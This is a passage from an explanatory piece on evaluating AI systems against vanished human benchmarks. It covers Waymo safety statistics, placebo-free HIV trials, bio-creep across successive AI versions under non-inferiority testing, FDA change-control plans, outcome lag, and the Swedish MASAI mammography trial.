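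By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles and been involved in two fatal crashes, though they didn't directly cause either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, divided the miles by the deaths and got a higher death rate than that of American drivers, who travel about 80 million miles per death. But most fatal crashes involve several vehicles, so a human-driven car is involved in one more often than that, about once every 56 million miles by The Argument's calculation. At that rate, human drivers would have been in 2.3 fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, compared with Waymo's two.

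We can learn almost nothing about deaths from two crashes against an expected 2.3. Waymo agrees that it needs more miles. Koopman has put the requirement at about two billion miles, according to Zipper, and at one billion in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. The large fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but a fall in deaths has not been measured.

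Critics also ask which humans belong in the benchmark. Waymo uses everyone who drives in the area, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. That benchmark suits a city that wants to know whether robotaxis do better than its current drivers. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a taxi would want a comparison with professional drivers, but Waymo says suitable public data on them don't exist.

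A report by Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans made this comparison for New York and found Waymo's cars more dangerous than the city's ride-hail drivers. Miller (2026) points out that a third of the report's statistical case comes from a single crash, in which a human driver going 98 miles per hour hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo.

Finally, Waymo's total combines many versions of its software. Koopman wants companies to restart the count after each major update, because a long good record could mask an unsafe new version. Comparing each version with the one before it also has problems.

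### How much can the benchmark age?

Human crash rates can change a lot in a short time. In Teoh and colleagues' data, the human rate of injury crashes in Phoenix rose by a third between 2022 and 2024, from 1.21 to 1.61 per million miles, while in San Francisco it fell by 22%, from 1.39 to 1.09. By 2024, a benchmark from 2022 would therefore have been too strict on Waymo in Phoenix and too generous in San Francisco.

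Neither error would have changed the conclusion. Waymo's injury rate in Phoenix in 2024 was 88% below the old human rate and 91% below the current one. In San Francisco, it was 84% below the old rate and 80% below the current one.

The same test works for future years. Based on the figures up to March 2026, the human rate would have to fall by about 82%, from 3.91 to 0.71, to match Waymo's. If human drivers improved by 3% a year, their rate would fall by about 26% over ten years (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74), to 2.88. Waymo's rate of 0.71 would still be 75% lower.

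In general, if the AI's measured advantage is a share e of the human rate, and people would have improved by a share g each year, the advantage disappears after

ln(1 − e) ÷ ln(1 − g) years.

The table shows how long this takes if the AI itself stays the same:

| AI's measured advantage | People improve 1% a year | 3% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 171 years | 56 years | 33 years |
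| 50% | 69 years | 23 years | 14 years |
| 20% | 22 years | 7 years | 4 years |
| 10% | 10 years | 3 years | 2 years |

Ordinary progress would take decades to match Waymo's reduction in injuries. The hospital AI that lowers the death rate from 10% to 9% achieves a relative reduction of only 10%, which ordinary progress could match in three years, making the historical control useless.

Errors can also compound. Suppose the benchmark is ten years old and the true human rate is now 26% lower, and the correction for unreported crashes was unnecessary. The human rate would then be 3.91 × 0.74 × 0.68 ≈ 1.97, and Waymo's rate would be 64% lower than that. If the location adjustment had also doubled the benchmark by mistake, the human rate would be about 0.98, and Waymo's would be 28% lower. That combination of mistakes is rather unlikely. But for a hospital AI with an advantage of 10%, any one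 of them would reverse the result.

Improvement may not be steady, because better technology could make human drivers much safer within a few years. To get some idea of the effect, researchers at the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo's insurance claims with those of people driving recent models, which have better safety features. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newer cars. This implies that the newer cars had about 20% fewer injury claims than average, a useful improvement but far too small to close the gap with Waymo.

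### Estimating a placebo group that doesn't exist

HIV researchers have also lost their untreated group, because placebos became hard to justify once there were pills that prevented infection. Trials now usually compare a new drug with an older one. *Study design approaches for future active-controlled HIV prevention trials* (Donnell, Kansiime and colleagues, 2024) discusses six ways to estimate the effect of a new drug compared with no drug. Four of them estimate the infection rate that a placebo group would have had.

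One method estimates the infection rate from people who volunteer for the trial. Everyone has an HIV test first, and those who test positive have a further laboratory test that shows whether the infection is recent. If 7,000 volunteers don't have HIV and 84 caught it within the last six months, the infection rate is roughly 84 ÷ (7,000 × 0.5), or 2.4 per 100 people per year.

Two trials of lenacapavir, an injection given every six months, used this method. *Twice-Yearly Lenacapavir or Daily F/TAF for HIV Prevention in Cisgender Women* (2024), by Linda-Gail Bekker, Moupali Das and colleagues, reports the first. The estimated background rate was 2.41 infections per 100 women per year. None of the 2,134 women who received lenacapavir became infected, and the confidence interval for their infection rate went up to 0.19. The drug could have had no effect only if the true background rate was at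 least 92% lower than the estimate.

The estimate also showed why the older drug was a poor comparison. The infection rate among women taking the established daily pill was 1.69 per 100 per year, not clearly lower than the background rate, mainly because many of them didn't take it regularly. A drug that only matched the pill in this trial might have prevented very few infections.

The method assumes that the infection rate before the trial would have continued during it and that the people tested were like those who enrolled. Donnell and colleagues warn that people who already know they have HIV are less likely to volunteer, which would make the estimate too low.

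A hospital network could try something similar with patients who have recently moved from places without the AI, by checking what went wrong in their earlier care. This might work for missed diagnoses or bad reactions to drugs, but it couldn't work for deaths, because patients who died before they could move would be missing from the group.

Another of Donnell and colleagues' methods estimates the missing group's HIV rate from a marker of risk. People at high risk of HIV often catch other sexually transmitted infections. Suppose earlier placebo groups had one HIV infection for every five cases of gonorrhoea. If a new trial has ten cases of gonorrhoea per 100 people a year, about two per 100 would have caught HIV each year without the drug. This assumes that the ratio still holds and that the drug doesn't affect gonorrhoea.

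The hospital equivalent is to calculate from the old records how often clinicians' patients died at each level of severity, and apply those rates to today's patients. This corrects for a change in who comes in, but not for better drugs, which would have changed the death rate at every level of severity.

The PrEPVacc trial used the method that is easiest to copy. While the researchers waited for approvals and prepared the trial, they enrolled people who might later take part and tested them for HIV every three months. Many organisations also need months to prepare an AI rollout, and they could use that time to record human results with the same definitions and checks they will later apply to the AI. The human results would still become outdated, but they would be comparable at the start.

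### When the AI breaks down

An outage briefly returns the work to people. It can serve as a valid experiment if its timing is unrelated to the cases and people work during it as they would in a settled service without AI.

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 worked much like a national outage. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared software developers in Italy with developers in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while their use of tools to bypass the ban increased. Neither the fall nor the recovery is a good guide to how much ChatGPT helped them, because the fall partly reflects the disruption and some of them had probably regained access by the time output recovered.

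An AI outage in a hospital would raise the same difficulty as the first month without weekend services did on the Melbourne wards. The results would help the hospital plan for emergencies, but they would be weak evidence of how a well-trained human service would perform.

The cause of an outage can also affect the results. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped and blocked junctions. Crash rates from that evening would reflect the dark junctions and blocked streets as well as the lack of working robotaxis. An outage caused by a faulty software update at a random hour would give a fairer comparison.

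Outages are also short. A network that admits 100,000 patients a year admits about 137 in a twelve-hour outage. Detecting a one-point difference in the death rate requires 7,100 patients, or about 52 such outages. A few might be enough for faster and more common outcomes, such as how long patients wait for a scan result.

### People who decide but don't act

Clinicians could also see the same information as the AI and record what they would have done, while the hospital follows the AI. The chest X-ray trial in Brazil is similar in that doctors write down their own reading before they see the AI's.

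This works well if the right answer becomes known no matter who made the decision. If a biopsy later shows which patients had cancer, the hospital can count how many cases the AI and the human each missed. But if only the patients the AI flags get a biopsy, the cancers that only the human spotted may stay hidden.

Treatment decisions are harder to judge because the hospital sees only what happens after following the AI. It can still calculate a range for the AI's effect. Suppose the clinician and the AI agree on 950 of 1,000 patients, and 8 of the other 50 die. At best, the clinician's choices would have saved all 8, making the death rate 0.8 percentage points lower. At worst, all 50 would have died, adding 42 deaths and making the rate 4.2 points higher. So the AI may have raised the death rate by up to 0.8 points or lowered it by up to 4.2. That range is wide, but it rules out a large increase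 in deaths, and it narrows as the two agree more often.

These limits assume that patients do equally well when the AI and the clinician make the same choice, which isn't true if the AI makes it an hour sooner. The method also assumes that people try as hard when their decisions don't count. Someone who has recorded 500 unused decisions may well stop paying attention, which would make the AI look better than it is. Paying people for accuracy might help, as might acting on a small random share of their decisions, though that would amount to a holdout.

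### A simulated human driver

Parallel decisions don't suit driving, where each action changes what happens next. Waymo instead uses a computer model of a driver who is sober, alert and looking at the danger, and runs the model and its own software through the same simulated crashes. Waymo fitted the model to near-crashes in which real drivers were watching the hazard, but no real person can stay in this state all the time (Kusano, 2023). The model is therefore a higher standard than the average driver.

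In 2022, Waymo reported a simulated test based on real fatal crashes. Its AI and a model of a human driver each took the place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The AI avoided 75% of the collisions and the model avoided 62.5%. The test needs no human drivers, so Waymo could repeat it even if every car drove itself.

The main assumptions are that the model reacts as an attentive person would and that reacting is what matters. A crash in January 2026 casts doubt on the second. A Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the road near a school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car hit the child at under 6 miles per hour after braking, whereas its model of an attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14.

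Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* explains Koopman's objection that this is the wrong comparison. A careful driver would have slowed down for the double-parked cars, crossing guard and children on the pavement before any child ran out. The model starts when the danger appears, so it leaves out people's ability to avoid dangerous situations.

Engineers could use recordings of how people drive past schools to build caution into the model. They would need to make those recordings while people still drive, and decide which drivers were careful enough to copy.

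## What goes wrong when each version is tested only against the last?

If each version of an AI system is tested only against the last, the system can end up worse than the people it replaced, even if every test result is correct. Testing this way is the obvious choice because a new human trial for every update would be slow and expensive. The system may then change a dozen times without anyone comparing it with people again.

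### Testing for "not worse"

Developers sometimes want to release a version that is no more accurate than the old one but runs faster or costs less. Drug companies are in a similar position when a new drug has fewer side effects than the standard one, and they use non-inferiority trials. Evaluators first choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of performance they will still count as "not worse". The new version passes if the confidence interval rules out a loss that large.

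Suppose a hospital's AI detects 90% of cancers and the margin for a new version is a loss of 2 percentage points. The new version detects 0.5 points fewer, with a confidence interval from 1.5 fewer to 0.5 more. It passes because even the worst plausible loss is smaller than 2 points. With the same measured loss in a smaller test, the interval might run from 2.5 points fewer to 1.5 more, and the version would fail.

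*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) describes two rules for choosing the margin in drug trials. The new drug should keep much of the standard drug's advantage over a placebo, typically at least half, and it should lose no more than is clinically acceptable given its other benefits. Researchers should use whichever rule gives the narrower margin. Where AI has replaced people, the human service takes the place of the placebo. If the AI detects 90% of cancers and people detect 85%, keeping half of the AI's 5-point advantage allows a loss of 2.5 points, so a margin of 2 points looks cautious.

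The test also permits an indirect comparison with people:

new AI − human = (new AI − old AI) + (old AI − human).

The hospital measures the difference between the two versions now and adds the old AI's lead over people from an earlier trial. In the example, the new version's lead over people is −0.5 + 5 = 4.5 points.

This sum is correct only if the old AI's lead is the same today as it was in the trial, which statisticians call the constancy assumption. Suppose the old AI still detects 90% of cancers, but better scanners introduced since the trial would let unaided readers detect 89%. The old AI's lead is now 1 point, and the new version's is 0.5 points instead of 4.5. The hospital can check the 90% by rerunning the old AI, but it can't check the 89% because it has no unaided readers left.

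The original trial may also have overstated the lead. Duro, Julious and Ren (2022), in *An investigation of the constancy of effect in Cochrane systematic reviews*, cite a calculation for two trials in sequence, where the second goes ahead only if the first is statistically significant. If the first has 80% power, its effect will be about 11% larger than the second's, because a trial is more likely to reach significance when chance inflates its result. Hospitals likewise tend to adopt an AI after a trial with good results.

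### Five passes in a row

Now suppose the hospital updates its AI five times. Each update lowers the detection rate by 1.5 points and passes because the loss is within the 2-point margin. People would still detect 85% of cancers throughout.

| Version | Cancers detected | Change from previous version | Lead over people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | none | +5.0 |
| 2 | 88.5% | −1.5 | +3.5 |
| 3 | 87.0% | −1.5 | +2.0 |
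| 4 | 85.5% | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 84.0% | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| 6 | 82.5% | −1.5 | −2.5 |

Version 5 is worse than people, but it passes just as version 2 did. Medical statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. Even an AI that gets only 0.1 points worse with each monthly update will lose a 5-point lead over people in a little over four years.

The comparison with people also becomes less certain with each update. To compare version 6 with people, the hospital must add six estimates, one from the original trial against people and five from the updates. If each has a standard error of 1 point and their errors are independent, the standard error of the sum is √6 ≈ 2.4 points. An estimate of −2.5 would then have a 95% confidence interval from −7.3 to +2.3, so version 6 could be much worse than people or somewhat better.

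A version that loses 1.5 points has only a 7% chance of passing a strict test with a 2-point margin and a standard error of 1 point. To pass 80% of the time, it would need a test with about 16,000 cancers, assuming the old and new versions disagree on 5% of them. But a developer who submits ten such versions to the smaller test has a better than even chance of getting at least one approved.

Versions that pass by luck also make the hospital's records misleading. With a standard error of 1 point, a version passes only if its measured loss is below about 0.04 points, so the recorded losses after five passes add up to at most 0.2 points. From these records, the hospital would conclude that version 6 is nearly 5 points ahead of people when it is really 2.5 points behind.

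Running every version on the same fixed set of cases would avoid much of this, because the scores of the versions in between cancel out when the gains from each version to the next are added up. However, developers can gradually tune their AI to a set they reuse, and the cases become less like current patients over time.

### Which earlier version should the test use?

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated several policies for approving updates to a diagnostic AI. They measured its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. To pass, an update had to improve at least one of these measures and lower the other by no more than 5 points.

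One policy compared each update with the version currently in use, and another compared it with the first approved version. Feng and colleagues also designed two policies that limit how often a bad update is approved.

Their Bad Approval Count policy compares each candidate with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest, and rejects it at the first failure. It also has an allowance for error, which in the simulations was an average of 0.2 bad approvals in any 15-round window. Testing a candidate uses some of the allowance, and the developer gets it back when the test drops out of the window. A developer who proposes many updates therefore faces stricter tests.

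The Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios policy adds a reward for real progress. An approved version becomes a "benchmark" if it proves better than the previous benchmark, and each new benchmark gives the developer more allowance. Feng and colleagues chose not to reward every approval, because a developer could then collect rewards by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other.

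The table shows the AI's sensitivity in three of the simulations, each averaged over 50 runs:

| Policy | Updates get steadily worse (final) | Updates rise and fall (final) | Updates bring large gains (average over time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Compare with first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Compare with current version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Bad Approval Count | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
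| Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

In the simulation of steady decline, each update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between the two. The developer could therefore truthfully advertise an improvement in every release. Under the policy of comparing each update with the current version, sensitivity and specificity still each fell by about 7 points.

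Comparing each update with the first version prevented this, but when the quality of updates rose and fell, it could let through one much worse than the version in use. Once the AI had improved from about 70% to 80%, an update still only had to match the original 70%. The hospital would never have fallen far below where it started, but it could have lost most of its gains.

The two error-controlling policies did well in both situations, but they approved updates more slowly when every update was a large improvement (last column). Average sensitivity in that simulation was 1.4 to 1.8 points lower than under the policy that used the current version. By the end, all the policies that allowed updates had reached about 80%.

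These results come from simulated AI systems judged on accuracy. Feng and colleagues excluded systems that prescribe treatment, whose value depends on how patients fare. Their guarantees also hold only if the versions' relative performance stays fairly constant. In another simulation, where updates were worse on average but looked better at certain times, sensitivity averaged 68.7% under the Bad Approval Count policy, compared with 71.2% if the hospital kept the first version.

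Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposed a policy for changing conditions. It learns from recent results how readily to approve updates, and it can make the AI abstain when no version seems reliable. Each abstention carries a fixed penalty, which limits how badly the system can do on average. In a hospital, though, somebody has to handle the cases on which the AI abstains, so this safeguard works only while competent people are available.

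### Does bio-creep happen with drugs?

Drug companies have run non-inferiority trials for decades, and the results suggest how common bio-creep is. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, looked for all such trials registered between 2000 and 2007 and obtained results for 63 of the 74 completed trials that met their criteria. The new treatments were on average slightly better than the standard ones, so they concluded that a general decline was not imminent.

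That is reassuring, but an average can hide a decline in one area of medicine, and the margins in use offer rather little protection. In Gladstone and Vach's sample of 174 trials, the median margin for yes-or-no outcomes was 10 percentage points. In their simulation, when 69% of the treatments entering these trials were worse than the standard, an average of 52% of those that passed were also worse. When half were worse at the start, the figure was 36%. The trials filter out some bad treatments, but the share of worse treatments among those that pass depends heavily on what companies submit. Beryl and Vach's positive average suggests that companies mostly submit treatments at least as good as the old ones.

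Many AI developers probably do the same, and a new generation of models often brings gains far larger than any margin. The danger is greater with frequent small updates, especially those meant to cut costs. A new drug takes years to develop, but an AI developer can release a new version every month and look at the latest results before deciding what to propose next.

To test constancy, Duro and colleagues checked whether the earlier trials of a treatment predicted the result of the newest one, using 236 meta-analyses that covered 2,489 placebo-controlled trials. They estimated that the newest effect was about 12% smaller than predicted, with a confidence interval from 24% smaller to 1% larger. Part of the shrinkage may have occurred because later trials were bigger and less prone to lucky results.

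A 12% reduction would shrink the AI's 5-point lead in the cancer example to 4.4 points. That loss of 0.6 points is much smaller than the 7.5 points lost through updates. But the 12% is an average across many treatments, and the reduction for any one of them could be very different.

### The argument over placebos in migraine trials

Migraine researchers are debating whether their trials still need a placebo group, which their other comparisons depend on. Several drugs can prevent migraine attacks by blocking CGRP, a molecule involved in migraine. In *A victim of its own progress*, Lev, Borovoi and colleagues (2026) argue that it is no longer ethical to give people with frequent migraine a placebo for 12 to 24 weeks, as prevention trials usually do. They want trials to compare new treatments with an existing drug by default.

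On the other side, the headache specialist Hans-Christoph Diener and colleagues have argued that trials without a placebo can mislead. An established drug may work poorly in a particular trial, and then even a useless new drug will look no worse. Such a trial lacks assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish effective treatments from ineffective ones. The problem is serious in migraine because many people improve on a placebo. In one meta-analysis cited by Lev and colleagues, about 21% of placebo patients improved by at least half. US and European regulators still treat placebo-controlled trials as the standard.

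AI evaluations can lack assay sensitivity too. If a test set contains only obvious tumours, version 1 and version 6 may both find 99% of them, and the test will show no loss even if version 6 misses far more subtle tumours than version 1.

Lev and colleagues accept that both problems are real and that bio-creep is a risk among the CGRP drugs, several of which have similar but not identical effects. They suggest basing margins partly on the older drug's original placebo trials. They also suggest three-arm trials, which compare the new drug, an older drug and a placebo. Patients in the placebo group would take it only briefly and would move to active treatment if their attacks became too frequent.

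The three-arm trial protects better because it measures the older drug's advantage again, whereas a margin based on old trials relies on that advantage having stayed constant. The equivalent for an AI is a short trial comparing the new version, an old version and people working without AI. A hospital could run one every few years and compare versions with each other in between. Feng and colleagues suggest a similar schedule, with automatic approval of routine updates and a thorough expert analysis every couple of years.

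### Keeping an old version running

A hospital that can't bring back a human comparison group can still keep a frozen reference version, an old version of the AI that still handles a random share of cases. It should freeze the version that was tested against people in the original trial, because only that version has a measured advantage over them.

In the cancer example, directly comparing versions 1 and 6 would show a loss of 7.5 points. With a standard error of 1 point, the confidence interval would run from 5.5 to 9.5, compared with 3.1 to 11.9 if the hospital added up the estimated changes from five separate updates. The comparison with people would combine two estimates instead of six, which would lower its standard error from 2.4 points to 1.4.

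A frozen version also helps separate changes in the AI from changes in the patients. Suppose the current version's detection rate falls from 90% to 87% over a year in which more patients come in with small, early tumours. If the frozen version detects only 84% of the same year's cancers, the updates have helped and something else caused the fall.

But comparing the AI with a frozen version shows only how much it has improved since that version, not how much better it is than people today. Suppose new scanners produce images unlike any in version 1's training data, and its detection rate drops from 90% to 84%. Version 6 detects 89%, which is 5 points more. Adding version 1's original 5-point lead over people suggests that version 6 is 10 points better than they are. If people could read the new images as well as the old ones, however, they would still detect 85%, and version 6's lead would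 be 4 points. Version 1's decline is a warning that the old lead no longer holds, but the new lead can't be calculated from it. If the scanners help people and leave version 1 unaffected, there may be no warning at all.

Keeping a frozen version in use has the same kinds of drawbacks as a human holdout. If the current version detects 3 percentage points more of the cancers, a frozen version that handles 1,000 cancers will miss about 30 more than the current one would. For some tasks, the hospital can avoid this harm by running the old version in the background on the current version's cases, as long as the hospital also follows up the scans that only the old version flags.

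A hospital can also use the original human trial to limit the total loss. Suppose version 1 beat people by 5 points in that trial, with a confidence interval from 3 to 7. A cautious hospital would assume a lead of 3 points and require every later version to keep at least half of it, so none could be more than 1.5 points worse than version 1, however many updates there had been. Version 3, which is 3 points worse, would fail. The hospital should also compare each update with the best version so far, because comparing it only with version 1 would allow later gains to be lost. This limit assumes that version 1's lead over people hasn't shrunk.

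### Reusing an old trial for a new version

An old trial can sometimes provide evidence about a version it didn't test. Chen and Oberst consider a trial in which some hospitals have an AI that raises alerts about certain patients and others have no AI. For many patients, a new version's output, alert or no alert, will match what happened in one of the two groups, and the trial already shows how such patients fared.

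For example, suppose a new version is as accurate as the old one and would sort 1,000 patients like this:

- It raises no alert for 800 patients. In the trial, 95% of such patients survived without an alert, or 760 people.
- It raises an alert for 150 patients whom the old version also flagged. With alerts, 80% survived, or 120 people.
- It raises an alert for 50 patients whom the old version would not have flagged. Nobody in the trial shows how such patients do with an alert, so anywhere from none to all 50 might survive.

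Overall survival with the new version is therefore between 88% and 93%. If survival was 90.5% without AI, the new version could be anywhere from 2.5 points worse to 2.5 points better. The range is 5 points wide because 5% of patients get an alert the trial never tested. If only five patients got such an alert, the range would be half a point wide.

An extra assumption can narrow the range a lot. If an alert never harms the patient who gets it, the 50 newly flagged patients would do at least as well as they did without one. Suppose 40 of them survived without an alert. Survival is then at least 92%, and the new version is between 1.5 and 2.5 points better than no AI.

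Chen and Oberst assume that patients without an alert fare as they would if the hospital had no AI. They also assume that, for a given alert, a more accurate AI doesn't lead to worse outcomes, since doctors have more reason to trust it. They recommend trials that include several versions, because these make it possible to check both assumptions and leave fewer kinds of alert untested. Doctors would soon ignore an AI that raised an alert for everyone, even though it would cover every case in theory.

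The method can save a hospital from running a new trial after every modest update. But it estimates how the new version would have done among the patients and doctors of the original trial. If a better drug has become available since then, the estimates of both survival rates and the AI's advantage may be out of date.

### US rules for pre-approved updates

US law partly protects against bio-creep in medical devices by specifying which version of a device others must use for comparison. Makers get many devices onto the market by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to an existing device, called the predicate. Since December 2022, the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4* has also let a company get a plan for future changes approved along with its device, then make those changes without a new application each time. Anyone who uses that device as a predicate must compare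 their own with the version that the FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan.

If a company gets version 1 cleared and updates it to version 4 under its plan, a competitor must therefore use version 1 as the comparison, or "predicate". But according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a modified device becomes an eligible predicate once the FDA has cleared it in a later application. If the company applies again with version 4, perhaps for a change the plan didn't cover, and the FDA clears it, the next device can use version 4 as its predicate. In that application, the FDA expects to see version 4's current performance, but it doesn't intend to reassess whether the changes already made under the plan were adequate. The FDA (2025) has since reissued the guidance under the same title.

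The plan must also describe each change in advance, and the FDA recommends that it include the criteria an update has to meet. An update that misses them departs from the plan and will probably need a new application. According to StarFish Medical, a medical device design firm, the company must also compare the modified AI with the original version. This comparison should catch a slow decline within a single plan, provided the criteria limit the total loss and not just the loss from each update.

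The section of law on these plans doesn't require a comparison with people or require companies to keep the original version running. A competitor may have only the original version's published test results from several years earlier, based on patients hospitals no longer see and scanners they no longer use.

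## How can the AI be judged when outcomes take years to appear?

Frequent updates are even harder to evaluate when results are slow. Suppose an AI reads each patient's scan once, and the hospital checks two years later whether the AI missed a cancer. By the time the hospital knows how well one version did, it will have updated the AI several times. The delay between the AI's action and when its result can be observed is called the outcome lag.

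### How far results fall behind

Suppose outcomes take 24 months to appear and the hospital installs a new version of the AI every 6 months. Version 1 reads its first scan in month 0, but the hospital can't begin to judge it until that patient's outcome is known in month 24, when version 5 is installed. Version 1 reads its last scans in month 6, so its results aren't complete until month 30, when version 6 is installed.

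If outcomes take time L to appear and each version of the AI lasts for time v, then L/v newer versions are released before a version's first results appear. With monthly updates and a two-year lag, that is 24 newer versions.

The delay makes it easy to blame the wrong version. If the number of missed cancers jumps in month 25, managers may suspect version 5, which they installed a month earlier, and go back to version 4. But the patients whose two years of follow-up ended in month 25 had their scans read by version 1. Going back to version 4 would not help them and might discard an improvement.

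Some tasks hardly have this problem. Anyone can check a ten-day weather forecast after ten days, so with a new version every six months, L/v is only about 0.05. Forecasters can also run an AI and an older method side by side and check both against the same weather, because forecasts don't affect the weather. A programmer can find out within minutes whether AI-written code passes its tests, but may need years to find out whether it is hard to maintain. An evaluator who looks only at the test results could easily miss problems that appear later.

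### Keeping the comparison group off the AI

If the AI makes repeated decisions about the same patients, a comparison group has to go without it until the outcomes have been measured. Suppose patients with heart failure have 1 emergency admission per 100 patients each month without the AI and 0.8 with it. Over 24 months, that makes 24 admissions per 100 patients without the AI and 19.2 with it, a difference of 4.8. If the hospital instead gives everyone the AI after 6 months, the former comparison group has 6 × 1 + 18 × 0.8 = 20.4 admissions per 100 patients over the 24 months. The difference is then 1.2, so an analyst who overlooked the switch would report a quarter of the true effect.

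A holdout for a slow outcome can be larger than its yearly enrolment suggests. If a hospital enrols 1,000 patients a year in the holdout and keeps each one off the AI for two years, 2,000 people are without it at any time. If the AI acts only once per patient, for example by choosing an implant, researchers only need to follow up the patients already enrolled, and the hospital can use the AI for everyone who comes later.

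A staggered rollout can also give a wrong result if its steps are shorter than the lag between decision and outcome. Suppose four hospitals switch to the AI in months 3, 6, 9 and 12, the study ends in month 15, and each outcome appears exactly 12 months after the decision that caused it. Every outcome in those 15 months comes from a decision made before month 3, when no hospital had the AI. If analysts assign each outcome to the month it appears, the "AI" periods will contain only the results of human decisions, and the AI will seem to have no effect.

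A shorter lag hides only part of the effect. With a lag of two months, two thirds of the results in each hospital's first three-month step come from decisions made under the old system, so the effect in that step looks a third of its true size. Analysts can avoid this error by recording each outcome under the date of the decision, but they must then wait the full lag after the last decision they want to include.

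### The Swedish mammography trial

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) shows how long it can take to get good evidence. Sweden invites most women in its screening programme to have a mammogram every 18 months to two years, and two radiologists normally read each one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading with an AI called Transpara. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one read each of the others.

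The first results came fairly quickly. Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.1 without it, according to Sánchez, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In the later analysis of the trial, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, a 29% increase with the AI, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. An expert panel noted in its position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which it took as a sign of real benefit.

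The panel may be right, but finding more cancers does not prove that women are better off. Some of the extra cancers might have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, and others might have been just as treatable at the next screening. The researchers therefore chose the number of interval cancers as the trial's main outcome, although it takes longer to measure. These are cancers diagnosed between screenings, which the last mammogram either missed or was too early to show. There should be fewer of them if the AI finds dangerous cancers earlier.

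The result appeared in January 2026, almost five years after the first woman joined the trial. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The whole interval is below 1.20, so the result met the 20% non-inferiority margin the researchers had set.

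The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. The result was close, because roughly two or three more in the AI group would have pushed the confidence interval past the margin. The trial shows that reading with the AI is unlikely to cause many more interval cancers, which matters to a screening service short of radiologists. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* overstates the finding on interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes an increase of up to 18%.

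The later result shows why the early one wasn't enough. In the AI group, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 at screening, but only 0.21 fewer appeared between screenings. That is about one fewer interval cancer for every seven extra cancers found. Even at the most favourable end of the confidence interval, the reduction would be about 0.62 per 1,000, less than half of the extra cancers. The rest would have turned up at a later screening, after the two years, or never.

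The trial also found that sensitivity, the share of cancers caught at screening, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Most of this rise follows from the higher detection rate, so it adds little separate evidence of benefit. If all 1.4 extra cancers had been harmless and the interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76) ≈ 78%. The kinds of interval cancer are more encouraging. Gommers and colleagues counted 75 invasive ones with the AI and 89 without it, and 38 larger ones with the AI and 48 without it, although they present these figures only as a description.

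The next round of screening could help show whether the extra cancers were dangerous ones caught early. If they were, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group than in the other group next time, provided they read both groups' mammograms in the same way. If the AI group's total stays 1.4 per 1,000 higher, many of the extra cancers were probably harmless. Kristina Lång, who led the research, told The ASCO Post that studies of future rounds would help show the long-term benefits and risks.

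Nobody yet knows whether the AI prevents deaths from breast cancer. Two years is too short to tell, and the comparison will weaken if women from both groups have their later mammograms read with AI. A colonoscopy trial suggests how long the answer could take. Researchers randomly invited some of 84,583 adults in Norway, Poland and Sweden to a single colonoscopy. After 13 years, the invited group had about 30% fewer bowel cancers but no statistically significant reduction in deaths from the disease, according to *Colonoscopy lowers CRC incidence but not mortality* (Becker's ASC Review). One difficulty was that deaths had become rarer in both groups since the researchers planned the trial, HCPLive (2026) reports. An AI with two new versions a year would go through 26 versions during a trial of that length.

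### The version that hospitals use now

MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. Version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, the same month the last women in the trial completed their two years of follow-up. Strictly speaking, the trial's main result therefore describes the older version.

Running the new version on old mammograms is a quick way to learn something about it, because researchers already know which women developed cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms from 2009 to 2018. Of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at those screenings, the old version gave the highest risk score to 87.1% and the new one to 93.5%. But of the 200 interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found, the old version gave the highest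 score to 90 and the new one to 89.

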